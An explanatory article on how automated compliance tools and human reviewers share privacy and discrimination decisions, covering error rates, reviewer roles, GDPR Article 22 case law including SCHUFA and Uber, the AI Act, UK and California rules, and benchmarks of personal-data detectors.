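# Automated compliance tools and human review in privacy and bias decisions

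## How software and people share compliance work

In hybrid governance, software does part of a compliance or decision task, and people do the rest or check the software's output. Companies and public bodies use it to apply privacy and anti-discrimination law. The software may be an automated compliance tool, which checks data, products or decisions against legal or internal rules, or a system that scores job applicants, borrowers or benefit claimants, with an employee answerable for the result. How much either arrangement protects people depends on which cases reach a human reviewer and what that reviewer can see and change.

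### A location feature on its way to launch

Suppose a team at a social media company wants to add a map that shows users which of their friends are nearby. The team fills in a questionnaire about what data the feature collects, why, how long the company keeps it, and who can see it. Before any person looks at the case, software compares the answers with a set of written rules. It returns a list of risks and the changes the team must make before release, such as asking users to opt in and deleting each position after 24 hours.

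The next step is routing, the rule that determines which cases close automatically and which go to a reviewer, a person who checks the automated output and can change the result. If the written rules cover everything in the team's answers, the team makes the changes and launches without a privacy specialist reading the proposal. If the software flags a problem or finds something the rules don't cover, the case goes to a specialist. IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach* describes a similar sequence for Meta's Risk Review programme.

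Now suppose that many of the app's users are under 18 and the questionnaire has no question about age. The software flags nothing, the case closes, and the map launches. An adult who has befriended a 14-year-old online can then see which street the child is on. A specialist might have asked who uses the app, and with good reason. *Examples of processing 'likely to result in high risk'*, a list from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, requires a formal risk assessment for location tracking combined with another risk factor, and separately for online services offered directly to children.

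Organizations required to assess privacy risks may still assess them poorly. The ICO found that the British Home Office had not adequately assessed how far its GPS tagging of migrants intruded on their privacy, according to Privacy International's *Analysis of the Disclosures following the ICO Enforcement Notice*.

### Checking products and deciding about people

Some tools check an organisation's own compliance. Examples include the map, a program that searches company files for personal data, one that drafts a risk assessment, and one that calculates whether a hiring test rejects women more often than men. Other systems, overseen by a person, make or recommend decisions about individuals, such as whether to offer someone a job, a loan or a benefit, or to suspend their account. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) gives the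 example of a bank employee who decides whether to lend after an AI system has assessed the customer's credit.

The two settings fail differently, although people often conflate them. A flaw in the map reaches every user on launch day, so many people can notice it, and one repair fixes it for all of them. A wrong loan refusal affects one applicant, who does not know how the system reached its result or how the bank treated anyone else. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that this opacity makes it hard for people to judge whether they have suffered discrimination.

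The bank's reviewer has a similar problem, because files arrive one at a time and each refusal can look defensible even when the refusals together fall mostly on one group. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a human oversight framework from researchers in computer science, psychology and law, therefore distinguishes the person who corrects single outputs in real time from the people who watch aggregate results over days or weeks. It gives group fairness as an example of something to watch in aggregate.

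The same system can appear in both settings. A bank has to assess a credit-scoring model before using it, because the ICO list covers decisions about access to a service that rest "to any extent" on automation. If the assessment misses a flaw, the flaw later causes thousands of separate refusals, each of which looks like ordinary bad luck to the applicant. Careful review of those refusals may help some applicants, but it does not fix the model, and a sound assessment of the model does not guarantee that any particular refusal is correct.

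### Personal data, impact assessments and discrimination

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, even if it doesn't include a name. For example, if a phone spends every night at one house and every weekday at one office, its location history will usually be enough to identify its owner. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, member states agreed in October 2026 to leave this definition unchanged in the Digital Omnibus, a proposed package of amendments to EU digital law. But they still have to negotiate the package with the European Parliament.

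An impact assessment is a structured report on how a planned product or system could harm people and what would reduce the harm. For the map, it would cover the danger of stalking and measures against it, such as showing a district instead of a street. Privacy experts have traditionally written these reports, according to *Privy* (2025), which presents an AI tool that helps product teams write them. US federal agencies must publish one for any system that collects personal information, and the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment, or DPIA, where processing is likely to result in a high risk. A shorter screening comes first. According to the ICO's *When do we need to do a DPIA?*, the screening looks only for red flags, and the DPIA then examines how likely and severe the harm is. In the map case, the screening went wrong, so no DPIA was done.

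Discrimination takes two legal forms. Direct discrimination (roughly "disparate treatment" in US law) occurs when someone treats a person worse because of a protected characteristic, as when an employer rejects an applicant for being an immigrant. Indirect discrimination (roughly "disparate impact") occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot justify it. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a company that trains software to find good employees, defined as those who are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, live further out and depend on unreliable transport, the software will score them lower even when they do better work than their colleagues. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it or even thinking about immigrants.

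### Misses and false alarms

A tool or a reviewer can make two kinds of error: missing a real problem, or raising a false alarm about a sound case. Suppose a company has 1,000 files, 50 of which contain personal data. If its scanning tool flags 60 files and 40 of those contain personal data, the tool has missed 10 files and raised 20 false alarms.

Recall is the share of real problems that the tool flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flags that are real problems, here 40 out of 60, or about 67%. These figures are more informative than accuracy, because a tool that flagged nothing would still be right about 950 of the 1,000 files. Raising one also tends to lower the other. If the company made the tool more sensitive, it might flag 200 files and catch 49 of the 50 problems. Recall would rise to 98%, but precision would drop below 25%, and someone would have to look through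 151 harmless files.

Zheng, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *PIA-Bench*, measured the recall and precision of five language models at identifying privacy risks. They gave the models only the system descriptions from 73 privacy impact assessments by US federal agencies, asked for up to ten risks for each assessment, and compared the answers with the risks the agencies had documented. GPT-5.4-mini had the best balance of the two measures, with a recall of 0.42 and a precision of 0.44. On average, it missed more than half of the documented risks, and more than half of its suggestions matched nothing in the agency's document. Some of those suggestions may have been real risks that the agency overlooked, but the scoring counts them as false alarms. All five models were small, so stronger models may do better.

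Miss rates also varied widely between kinds of risk, which the averages don't show. Across all five models, Zheng and colleagues found a miss rate of 30.5% for security breaches and unauthorised access, and 91.2% for obstacles that stop people from seeing, correcting or challenging the data an agency holds about them. A company that knew only a tool's overall recall would not know which risks most need human review.

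Whether a missed problem or a false alarm does more harm depends on the setting. When a tool screens products, a missed problem reaches users, while a false alarm takes up about an hour of a specialist's time. When a system flags benefit claims as fraudulent, a false alarm can cut off an honest claimant's income.

### Where the person stands

The phrase "a human reviews it" can describe quite different jobs. The table lists five, with invented examples, and is best read starting with the second column.

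| Position | If the person does nothing | Checking a product | Deciding about an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides with advice | There is no decision | A privacy lawyer reads the software's list of risks and writes the verdict | A loan officer reads a credit score and decides |
| Approves each output | The output has no effect | The launch waits for a signature | A caseworker must confirm each benefit suspension |
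| Can veto | The output takes effect | The launch goes ahead after two days unless a specialist stops it | A recruiter has one day to rescue applicants before rejections go out |
| Monitors and samples | The output has already taken effect | An auditor reads one closed case in fifty | A manager compares refusal rates between groups each week |
| Hears appeals | The outcome stands | A product team contests a change that the software demanded | A user contests an account suspension |

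The sharpest division is between requiring a person's approval and letting them veto. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call a required approval a gate and a veto a switch. They distinguish the two by what would happen without the person. A process with a gate would stop, while one with a switch would continue to its default result. When reviewers fall ill or fall behind, an approval system builds up a backlog that managers notice, but a veto system keeps releasing products that nobody has looked at.

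A gate that requires human approval is not always safer, because the person may click "approve" on every case without checking anything. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared person with a veto can protect people better than a perfunctory approver, and the legal test of human involvement has to deal with this problem. A monitor who reads last week's logs can change how the system behaves next week, but last week's refusals stand unless the organisation holds the whole batch until the monitor has finished. Appeals begin only when the affected person knows of the decision and suspects that it is wrong.

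In a sixth position, which comes before the other five, a person writes the rules that the software applies and revises them when results look bad. Baum and Laux count this as a form of human control, exercised in advance. So a company whose specialists wrote every rule can truthfully claim that humans control its reviews, even though no human looked at the map.

### Grading the automation

The positions describe who settles the outcome, but not how much of the work before and after that point the software does. The usual starting point for that question is still *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, published in 2000 by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who researched how people work with machines. Its scale for decisions has ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers options, from a complete set down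 to a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, and the person is less and less assured of being told afterwards. At level 10 it acts without any human involvement. Baum and Laux object that the scale makes the step from 5 to 6 look like one more increment, when it is the point at which the software no longer needs a person's approval to act.

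The model's more useful idea for compliance work is that different parts of a task can be automated to different degrees. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens separated gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying the decision out, and graded each from manual to fully automatic. In the map case, gathering is mostly manual because the team types in the answers by hand. Analysis is automatic, and so is the decision whenever the written rules cover the case. Carrying out the decision is manual if the team is trusted to make the changes, and automatic if the release system blocks the launch until they are in place. A bank loan can divide the work in nearly the opposite way, with software pulling the credit file and computing the score, an employee deciding, and software paying out the money.

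The bank can fairly describe its loans as human decisions, even though everything the employee knows about the applicant may have come through the automated steps. Baum and Laux suggest asking whether the person could, in principle, have formed the same judgement by independent means. A loan officer could do so by telephoning the applicant to ask about a missed payment. A privacy specialist who sees only the software's summary of the map proposal has no such means, and would miss the teenagers just as the software did, even if the specialist signed off on the decision.

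### Why organisations combine the two

The first argument for software is the volume of work. *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta*, by the company's chief compliance and privacy officer, Protti (2026), reports that Meta carries out tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. Few organisations could give each of that many cases a specialist's full attention. But software saves labour only if reviewers do not spend the time it frees on false alarms or on repeating its checks.

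Protti also claims consistency, meaning the same standards for every product. Software does apply a rule the same way every time, but that includes bad rules, so consistency is useful when someone has checked the rule. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, modelled on its own past admissions. The earlier selectors had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced their bias.

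The main argument for human review is that people can understand context. EPIC's *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, a critique from a US privacy advocacy group, holds that judging a product's risks requires understanding who will use it, how they will use it and whom it will affect. Protti's account does not really dispute this, since it reserves novel and high-impact cases for experts. The argument holds only when the reviewer has context that the software lacks and uses it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without adequate checking, makes reviewers less likely to use that context.

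The remaining reason for human review is accountability, because a named person answers for the outcome and can correct it. This can also fail, leaving the affected person worse off than an openly automatic system would. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes its overseers responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. Reviewers may contribute to this illusion. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that people sometimes follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. A loan applicant who asks who refused the loan is then given the name of an employee who was leaving the decision to the software.

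## What the law requires of a human reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing. Regulators and courts look at what the human reviewer contributed, so a bank cannot avoid the article just by putting an employee's name on an automatic loan refusal. If the employee took a real part in the refusal, the article does not apply. Otherwise, the bank needs one of three legal grounds for deciding automatically, and it usually has to give the applicant a way to challenge the result.

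Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions about individuals. Launching a friend map is a decision about a product, so Article 22 gives users no right to have a specialist check it first. If the map needs an impact assessment, a company with a data protection officer must ask that officer for advice, but the GDPR doesn't limit how much of the assessment can be written by software.

### What counts as an automated decision

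Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's data protection authorities treated this right as a prohibition in guidelines they revised in 2018, and the Court of Justice of the EU took the same view in 2023. A company therefore breaks the law when it makes a forbidden decision, even if the person affected never objects.

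The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court reads the word broadly. It covers formal refusals and also acts such as blocking a driver's account or, in some circumstances, calculating a score.

A legal effect changes someone's rights or legal status. Examples in the guidelines include cancelling a contract, denying housing benefit and refusing entry to a country. Refusing someone credit or a job can be similarly significant. Under the guidelines, this depends on how much the decision changes the person's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes the person from something. A system that picks which shoe advert someone sees normally has neither kind of effect. As the trade publication PPC Land points out, the line depends on the consequence for the person, regardless of whether the software is called AI.

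Human review of one case does not count as review of another. If a bank decides 900 of 1,000 loan applications automatically and sends 100 to loan officers, the officers' work does not make the other 900 decisions human, however careful they are. The bank's routing rule determines which applicants get a human decision and which must rely on the protections in Article 22.

### When a company may decide automatically

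Article 22 has three exceptions. A company may take a solely automated decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The company may base such a decision on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it needs suitable safeguards in both cases.

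Most of the argument is about the word "necessary". Under the 2018 guidelines, automation is not necessary if the company could reach the same goal by another effective, less intrusive method. It might be necessary, for example, for an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and cannot practically find suitable candidates without software to sift out the irrelevant ones. An employer with sixty applications would have difficulty showing that it needed the software.

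Article 22 requires a company that relies on a contract or on consent to make a fully automated decision to let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If a loan applicant contests a refusal, it stands until the loan officer reviewing the complaint changes it. Under the guidelines, that officer should examine all the relevant data again, including anything new the applicant supplies. Article 22 does not apply if a loan officer makes the decision before the refusal goes out.

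Review on request only helps people who know they can ask for it. PPC Land reports that in a survey by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), almost 40% of people in the Netherlands did not know they could ask for a person to step in.

### The test for a real reviewer

The guidelines require human oversight to be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A literal reading of "solely" in Article 22 would exclude any decision that a person had touched, so a company could avoid the article by paying someone to click "approve".

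A loan officer who needs a manager's permission to depart from the score, but not to follow it, has little authority. An officer who cannot tell whether a low score comes from missed payments or a short credit history is not competent to judge it. An officer who sees only the score and a green or red light has not considered the relevant data, even if they could open the applicant's payslips in another system. The test does not mention time, but an officer with forty seconds for each file cannot consider that data.

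The guidelines also consider whether reviewers use their authority, not just whether they have it. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. A draft that the AP put out for consultation in March 2025 takes a similar position. According to PPC Land, it requires assessors to have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when a case calls for it.

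Some reviewer roles fit this test better than others. A caseworker who must confirm each benefit suspension can meet it if given the means to check. A recruiter with one day to reverse rejections before they go out will find it harder, because rejections of applicants whose files the recruiter never opened look solely automated, even if the recruiter reviewed others. An auditor who samples last week's refusals is too late to take part in any of those decisions. Baum and Laux may be right that a well-prepared veto can be better than a perfunctory approval, but Article 22 applies to each decision, and a veto that nobody considered using adds no human judgement to that decision.

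### When the score is already the decision

Sometimes one company runs the software and another employs the reviewer. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to pay their debts and passes the scores to lenders. A person who had failed to get a loan asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weight it gave each item as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

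The Court of Justice rejected that argument on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court held that, on those facts, calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain an automated decision to the applicant, because it had not made one. The bank would have to give an explanation but could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

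After the ruling, a loan officer's signature on a refusal may come too late to matter, because another company has already made the automated decision. The officer's review is more likely to count if it weighs the score against payslips and a phone call to the applicant. The Court did not say how much weight a lender must give a score before it "draws strongly" on it. A high rate of agreement between officers and scores does not answer the question, since a careful officer would also agree with an accurate score most of the time. Files where the score and the other evidence conflict would be more revealing, because they show which one the officers followed.

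Regulators and courts have kept applying Article 22 to credit checks. PPC Land reports that Austria's regulator found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful under the article in September 2025, and that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before site visits.

### What the person can find out

To contest a refusal properly, an applicant has to know what went into it. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and the Court explained that phrase on 27 February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed them as not creditworthy in an automated check.

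According to the ruling, the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because hardly anyone could understand it. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A customer might learn that they would have passed the check with one missed payment instead of three.

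A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to know. It is still hard to distinguish a general description of a system from an explanation of one person's result, and the AP opened a consultation on a draft about this in April 2026.

The ruling is about what applicants can demand, but a reviewer needs much the same information. A loan officer who can't find out why the score is low has no good way to judge whether it is wrong, so even an experienced officer may not be competent in the guidelines' sense.

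### Two cases against Uber

Drivers have challenged Uber under the same article before a regulator and in court, and the two cases differ in whether any person took part in the decisions.

The regulator's case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of Uber drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* gives the number of drivers as 171. The Dutch authority led the investigation, in cooperation with the CNIL, because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam.

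According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint concerned automation, the information Uber gave drivers, and its transfers of their data outside the EU. The last two led to fines of €10 million in December 2023 and €290 million in July 2024. The AP announced the final decision, on automation, on 21 August 2026, with a fine of €824,990,000.

The AP examined incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software tracked drivers' behaviour and the ratings passengers gave them. It temporarily deactivated a driver's account if it detected signs of fraud or a rating that was too low, and made the deactivation permanent if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The AP found, in the CNIL's words, a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated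 decisions, which broke a separate duty under Article 13.

Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said that the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". Such a review would have kept them outside Article 22. Uber could lawfully have scored its drivers and deactivated some of them if someone with the power to say no had considered each case.

The fine was about 46% of the legal maximum, according to PPC Land. The GDPR caps such fines at 4% of worldwide annual turnover, and Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the maximum was roughly €1.78 billion. The AP has not said how much of the fine was for the automated decisions and how much was for the poor information. Uber has stopped the practice, according to the European Data Protection Board, and has appealed, but no court has given a final ruling.

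In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to judge how good a human review was, which the AP had not had to do because its case involved no reviewer. Drivers had brought the case after Uber removed them from the platform for alleged fraud. Uber said that people had made those decisions. A specialist risk team investigated the signals from the software, and two of its employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. If they disagreed, a third decided.

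The court held that the human part of Uber's procedure was not much more than a purely symbolic act, and that Article 22 applied, even though the procedure was stricter on paper than the one most loan applicants get. Uber had not supplied enough evidence of what the employees were qualified to judge or what they had done in each driver's case. It could name the reviewers, but it also needed records showing what they looked at and why they reached their conclusion.

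The two cases also cover partly different decisions. The CNIL's summary of the fine lists temporary deactivation for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivation for low ratings. It does not list permanent deactivation for fraud, a decision in which Uber said its risk team was involved.

### The AI Act's duties on makers and users

Article 22 of the GDPR does not restrict a bank's loan decisions if its loan officers really make them. The bank may still have duties under the AI Act, the EU's product law for AI, because that law applies to certain uses of AI even when a person makes the final decision. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including filtering job applications, assessing people's creditworthiness and helping decide who gets public benefits.

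Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In proportion to the risk, these people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system.

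The same article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it, especially when the system makes recommendations for people to act on. Statutes rarely name a psychological effect, and the drafters clearly saw that a person with every formal power may still accept the machine's output. But the duty is modest. A provider might try to meet it with an on-screen warning or a page in the manual, and a reviewer who is aware of the bias can still give in to it.

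The Act requires more than one reviewer for only one use, the remote identification of people from biometric data, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate, although a false match can do great harm in those areas. Separate checks matter because a second person who sees that a colleague has already confirmed the match has a reason not to look closely. Review by two people can still be inadequate, as the example of Uber's risk team shows.

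Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. A deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Before using a high-risk system on workers, an employer must tell them and their representatives. A deployer must also inform people when it uses a system listed in Annex III to make, or help make, decisions about them.

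The two articles split responsibility between the provider and the deployer, so one company can do its part without helping the applicant. A provider may build an excellent override button that the deployer's staff are too busy to use, or a deployer may train its staff well on a system that gives no reasons for its scores.

None of these duties apply yet to the systems in Annex III. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system on the EU market before the new date comes under the duties only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

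A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay in use at private companies for years without Article 14 or Article 26 of the EU AI Act applying to it. Article 22 of the GDPR has no exemption for older systems. The amending regulation also widened the legal basis for using sensitive data to detect bias, but according to EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, it left the Act's basic structure intact.

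### The proposed rewrite of Article 22

EU lawmakers are still working on the second part of the Digital Omnibus, which covers data protection. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to list the conditions under which a company may make automated decisions, instead of giving people a right. The Commission also wanted to settle the argument over "necessary" by specifying that an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

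Member states pushed back on the first change. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed an early compromise text in the Council of the European Union, where national governments negotiate, because it appeared to drop the new structure of Article 22. The Council's draft negotiating mandate from June 2026, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), again refers to a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions.

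The second change fared better. A recital in the June draft explains that a company may make a decision automatically even if a person could also make it. If several automated methods are equally effective, the company should use the least intrusive. An applicant could then no longer object to a bank's automated refusal on the ground that a loan officer could have decided. The applicant could still ask for human intervention after the refusal, so protection would shift from review before a decision to review on request.

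The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the European Union's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. In describing the agreement, White covers personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting but mentions no change to Article 22. The June wording is therefore a guide to what governments were prepared to accept, and the October text may differ.

The EU institutions have not started negotiating. The European Parliament had not yet adopted a position when Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, described the Council's text. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Parliament should reach one in February, and that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Until a new law takes effect, companies have to comply with Article 22 as it stands.

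### The rules in Britain and California

The UK has moved towards review on request. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. A company may now take most significant decisions by software alone if it has an ordinary lawful basis for using the data, which need not be a contract or consent. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data.

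Under Article 22A, which puts the regulators' idea into statute, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act does not say what a reviewer has to do for their involvement to be meaningful, but Article 22D allows the government to specify by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement.

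Under the ICO's guidance on AI and data protection, reviewers should take an active part and have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. They should also consider all the available input data and factors that the system left out, so a second look at the same file is not enough. A British company that fails the test may usually keep the automated decision if it provides the safeguards, whereas an EU company without a valid exception has broken a prohibition.

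California's privacy regulations apply to automated decisions from 1 January 2027. They cover businesses that use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about matters such as loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. A business stays outside these rules if a human reviewer is involved. To count as involved, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

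A business without such a reviewer must notify people in advance and generally let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. California's definition closely resembles the European test, but it is in the regulation itself rather than in guidance.

California also has a separate employment law, SB 947, which applies from 1 July 2027. It covers the same subject as SB 7, a bill on automated management that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025. SB 7 would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relied mainly on such a system would have needed a reviewer to gather other relevant information, such as personnel files, work products or witness interviews. A reviewer who has to collect evidence independently is much less likely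 to simply approve the system's output, but the review takes far longer.

| Rules | What triggers the duty | When review must happen | What the reviewer must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Before the decision, to keep it outside the article; on request afterwards, if the company relies on a contract or consent | Consider all the relevant data and change the decision |
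| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | Use of a high-risk system, even if a person decides | While the system is in use; before anyone acts on a remote biometric match | Understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it |
| UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | On request, after the decision | Go against the recommendation, using the input data and other factors (from the ICO's guidance) |
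| California privacy regulations | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces a human decision on loans, jobs, housing and similar matters | Before the decision, to stay outside the rules; on appeal, if the business offers that instead of an opt-out | Interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and change the decision |

A multinational employer could use one recruitment tool and be subject to all four sets of rules. If its recruiters read every application properly, Article 22 and the Californian regulations on automated decisions do not apply, but the AI Act's duties still do. If software rejects most applicants before a recruiter sees them, the employer must have a valid exception in the EU, provide safeguards in Britain, and, in California, offer an opt-out or an appeal or qualify for another exemption.

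EU regulators will also look more closely at recruitment. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, has chosen it as the subject of its coordinated enforcement for 2027. In these yearly actions, authorities in many countries examine the same subject and compare their findings. The AI Act's duties on recruitment systems don't begin until late that year, so the authorities will mainly be checking whether employers comply with the GDPR.

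### Whether the test rewards token review

Article 22 either applies or it doesn't, which critics say gives companies a reason to hire the cheapest reviewer who will let them avoid it. Suppose a bank refuses 500 loans a day by software. If it admits that the refusals are automatic, it has to justify them under one of the exceptions, explain them and handle requests for human intervention. If it pays two employees to confirm 250 refusals each, it can claim that none of these duties apply. The applicants then lose the protections for automated decisions, although each reviewer has less than two minutes per application in an eight-hour day.

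The incentive gets worse as the software becomes more accurate. A bank with a very accurate system has little reason to spend money on careful review, because its reviewers would rarely find anything to change, but it still has every reason to employ them. The test also doesn't depend on results, so a bank can pass it with competent reviewers who are just as biased as the software. Experiments are needed to find out whether reviewers prevent discrimination at all.

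Under regulators' 2018 guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement through token review. It should record in its impact assessment how far people are involved in the decision and at what stage. The two employees' review of 250 refusals each a day would very probably be inadequate, because nobody can consider all the relevant data on a loan in under two minutes. The bank would then be making 500 unlawful decisions a day unless one of the exceptions applied.

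This is a good legal answer, but in practice it depends on somebody checking whether the employee who signed the decision actually reviewed it. An applicant who receives a refusal with an employee's name on it has little reason to suspect that the employee did nothing. Even if the applicant sues, the outcome can be uncertain. The Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account of its two-person reviews in 2021, and the Court of Appeal did not call those reviews symbolic until two years later.

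## How tools carry out the first privacy check

A company can't protect, delete or hand over personal data it doesn't know it has, so many privacy checks begin with software that looks for such data. Other tools compare a product's plan or code with privacy requirements, or draft the impact assessment. All of these tools run before a person looks at the case. Researchers have found that their accuracy depends heavily on whose data is in the test and how well someone has described the product.

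### Finding personal data

The tool scans a database or a collection of text, such as emails and chat logs, and lists the places where personal data appears, each with a label such as "phone number". Another program can then mask or delete the data. Databases are easier to scan than free text because a column headed "dob" and full of dates needs little interpretation. For free text, developers use three methods, often in combination.

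The oldest method is pattern matching. A developer specifies the format of an identifier, such as sixteen digits for a payment card, and the program flags every string that fits. Card numbers also contain a check digit that must agree with the other digits, which rules out most chance matches. Phone numbers have no check digit. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) describes running a detector called R&R over the Pile, a huge collection of text used to train language models. R&R flagged about 1.28 million phone numbers, but the researchers estimated from a sample checked by hand that only 278,000 were real. An older detector had a precision of nearly zero.

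Patterns can't find names, because names have no fixed format, so tools use named entity recognition. Developers train a model on text in which people have marked the names, places and organisations, and the model learns to use the surrounding words as cues. It finds only the categories it was trained on. A large language model is more flexible, because the developer lists the kinds of personal data in an instruction, but it needs far more computing power per document.

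*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compares five detectors on 1,000 artificial records in 25 languages, with 51 types of personal data. The table gives each detector's F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. It also gives recall on the most sensitive data, which here includes health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth.

| Detector | Method | F1 | Recall on the most sensitive data |
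|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Presidio | Patterns plus entity recognition | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | Entity recognition with adjustable categories | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Trained classifier with eight broad categories | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Language model | 0.64 | 0.77 |

Presidio found 23% of the least sensitive items, such as cities and job titles, but only 7% of the most sensitive. It also found 2% of partial identifiers, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of an account number, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. The language models' lead on sensitive data may be smaller in practice because, as Vats and colleagues point out, generated text tends to state sensitive details plainly. A real email may mention that someone is going to Mass without using the word "Catholic".

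A detector can find most of the personal data in a text and still be useless if too many of its flags are wrong. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) tested detectors on tutoring conversations, where the numbers in an exercise can look like identifiers. Presidio found about 75% of the personal data, but three out of four of its flags were wrong. Language models found a similar share, and prompts that accounted for which parts of a message were mathematics cut false alarms by up to 90%.

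Most text in a company's files contains nothing personal, so even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) therefore fixes the rate at 0.1% on ordinary chatbot conversations and compares how much personal information each detector still finds. At that rate, a company that scans ten million harmless messages would get 10,000 false alarms.

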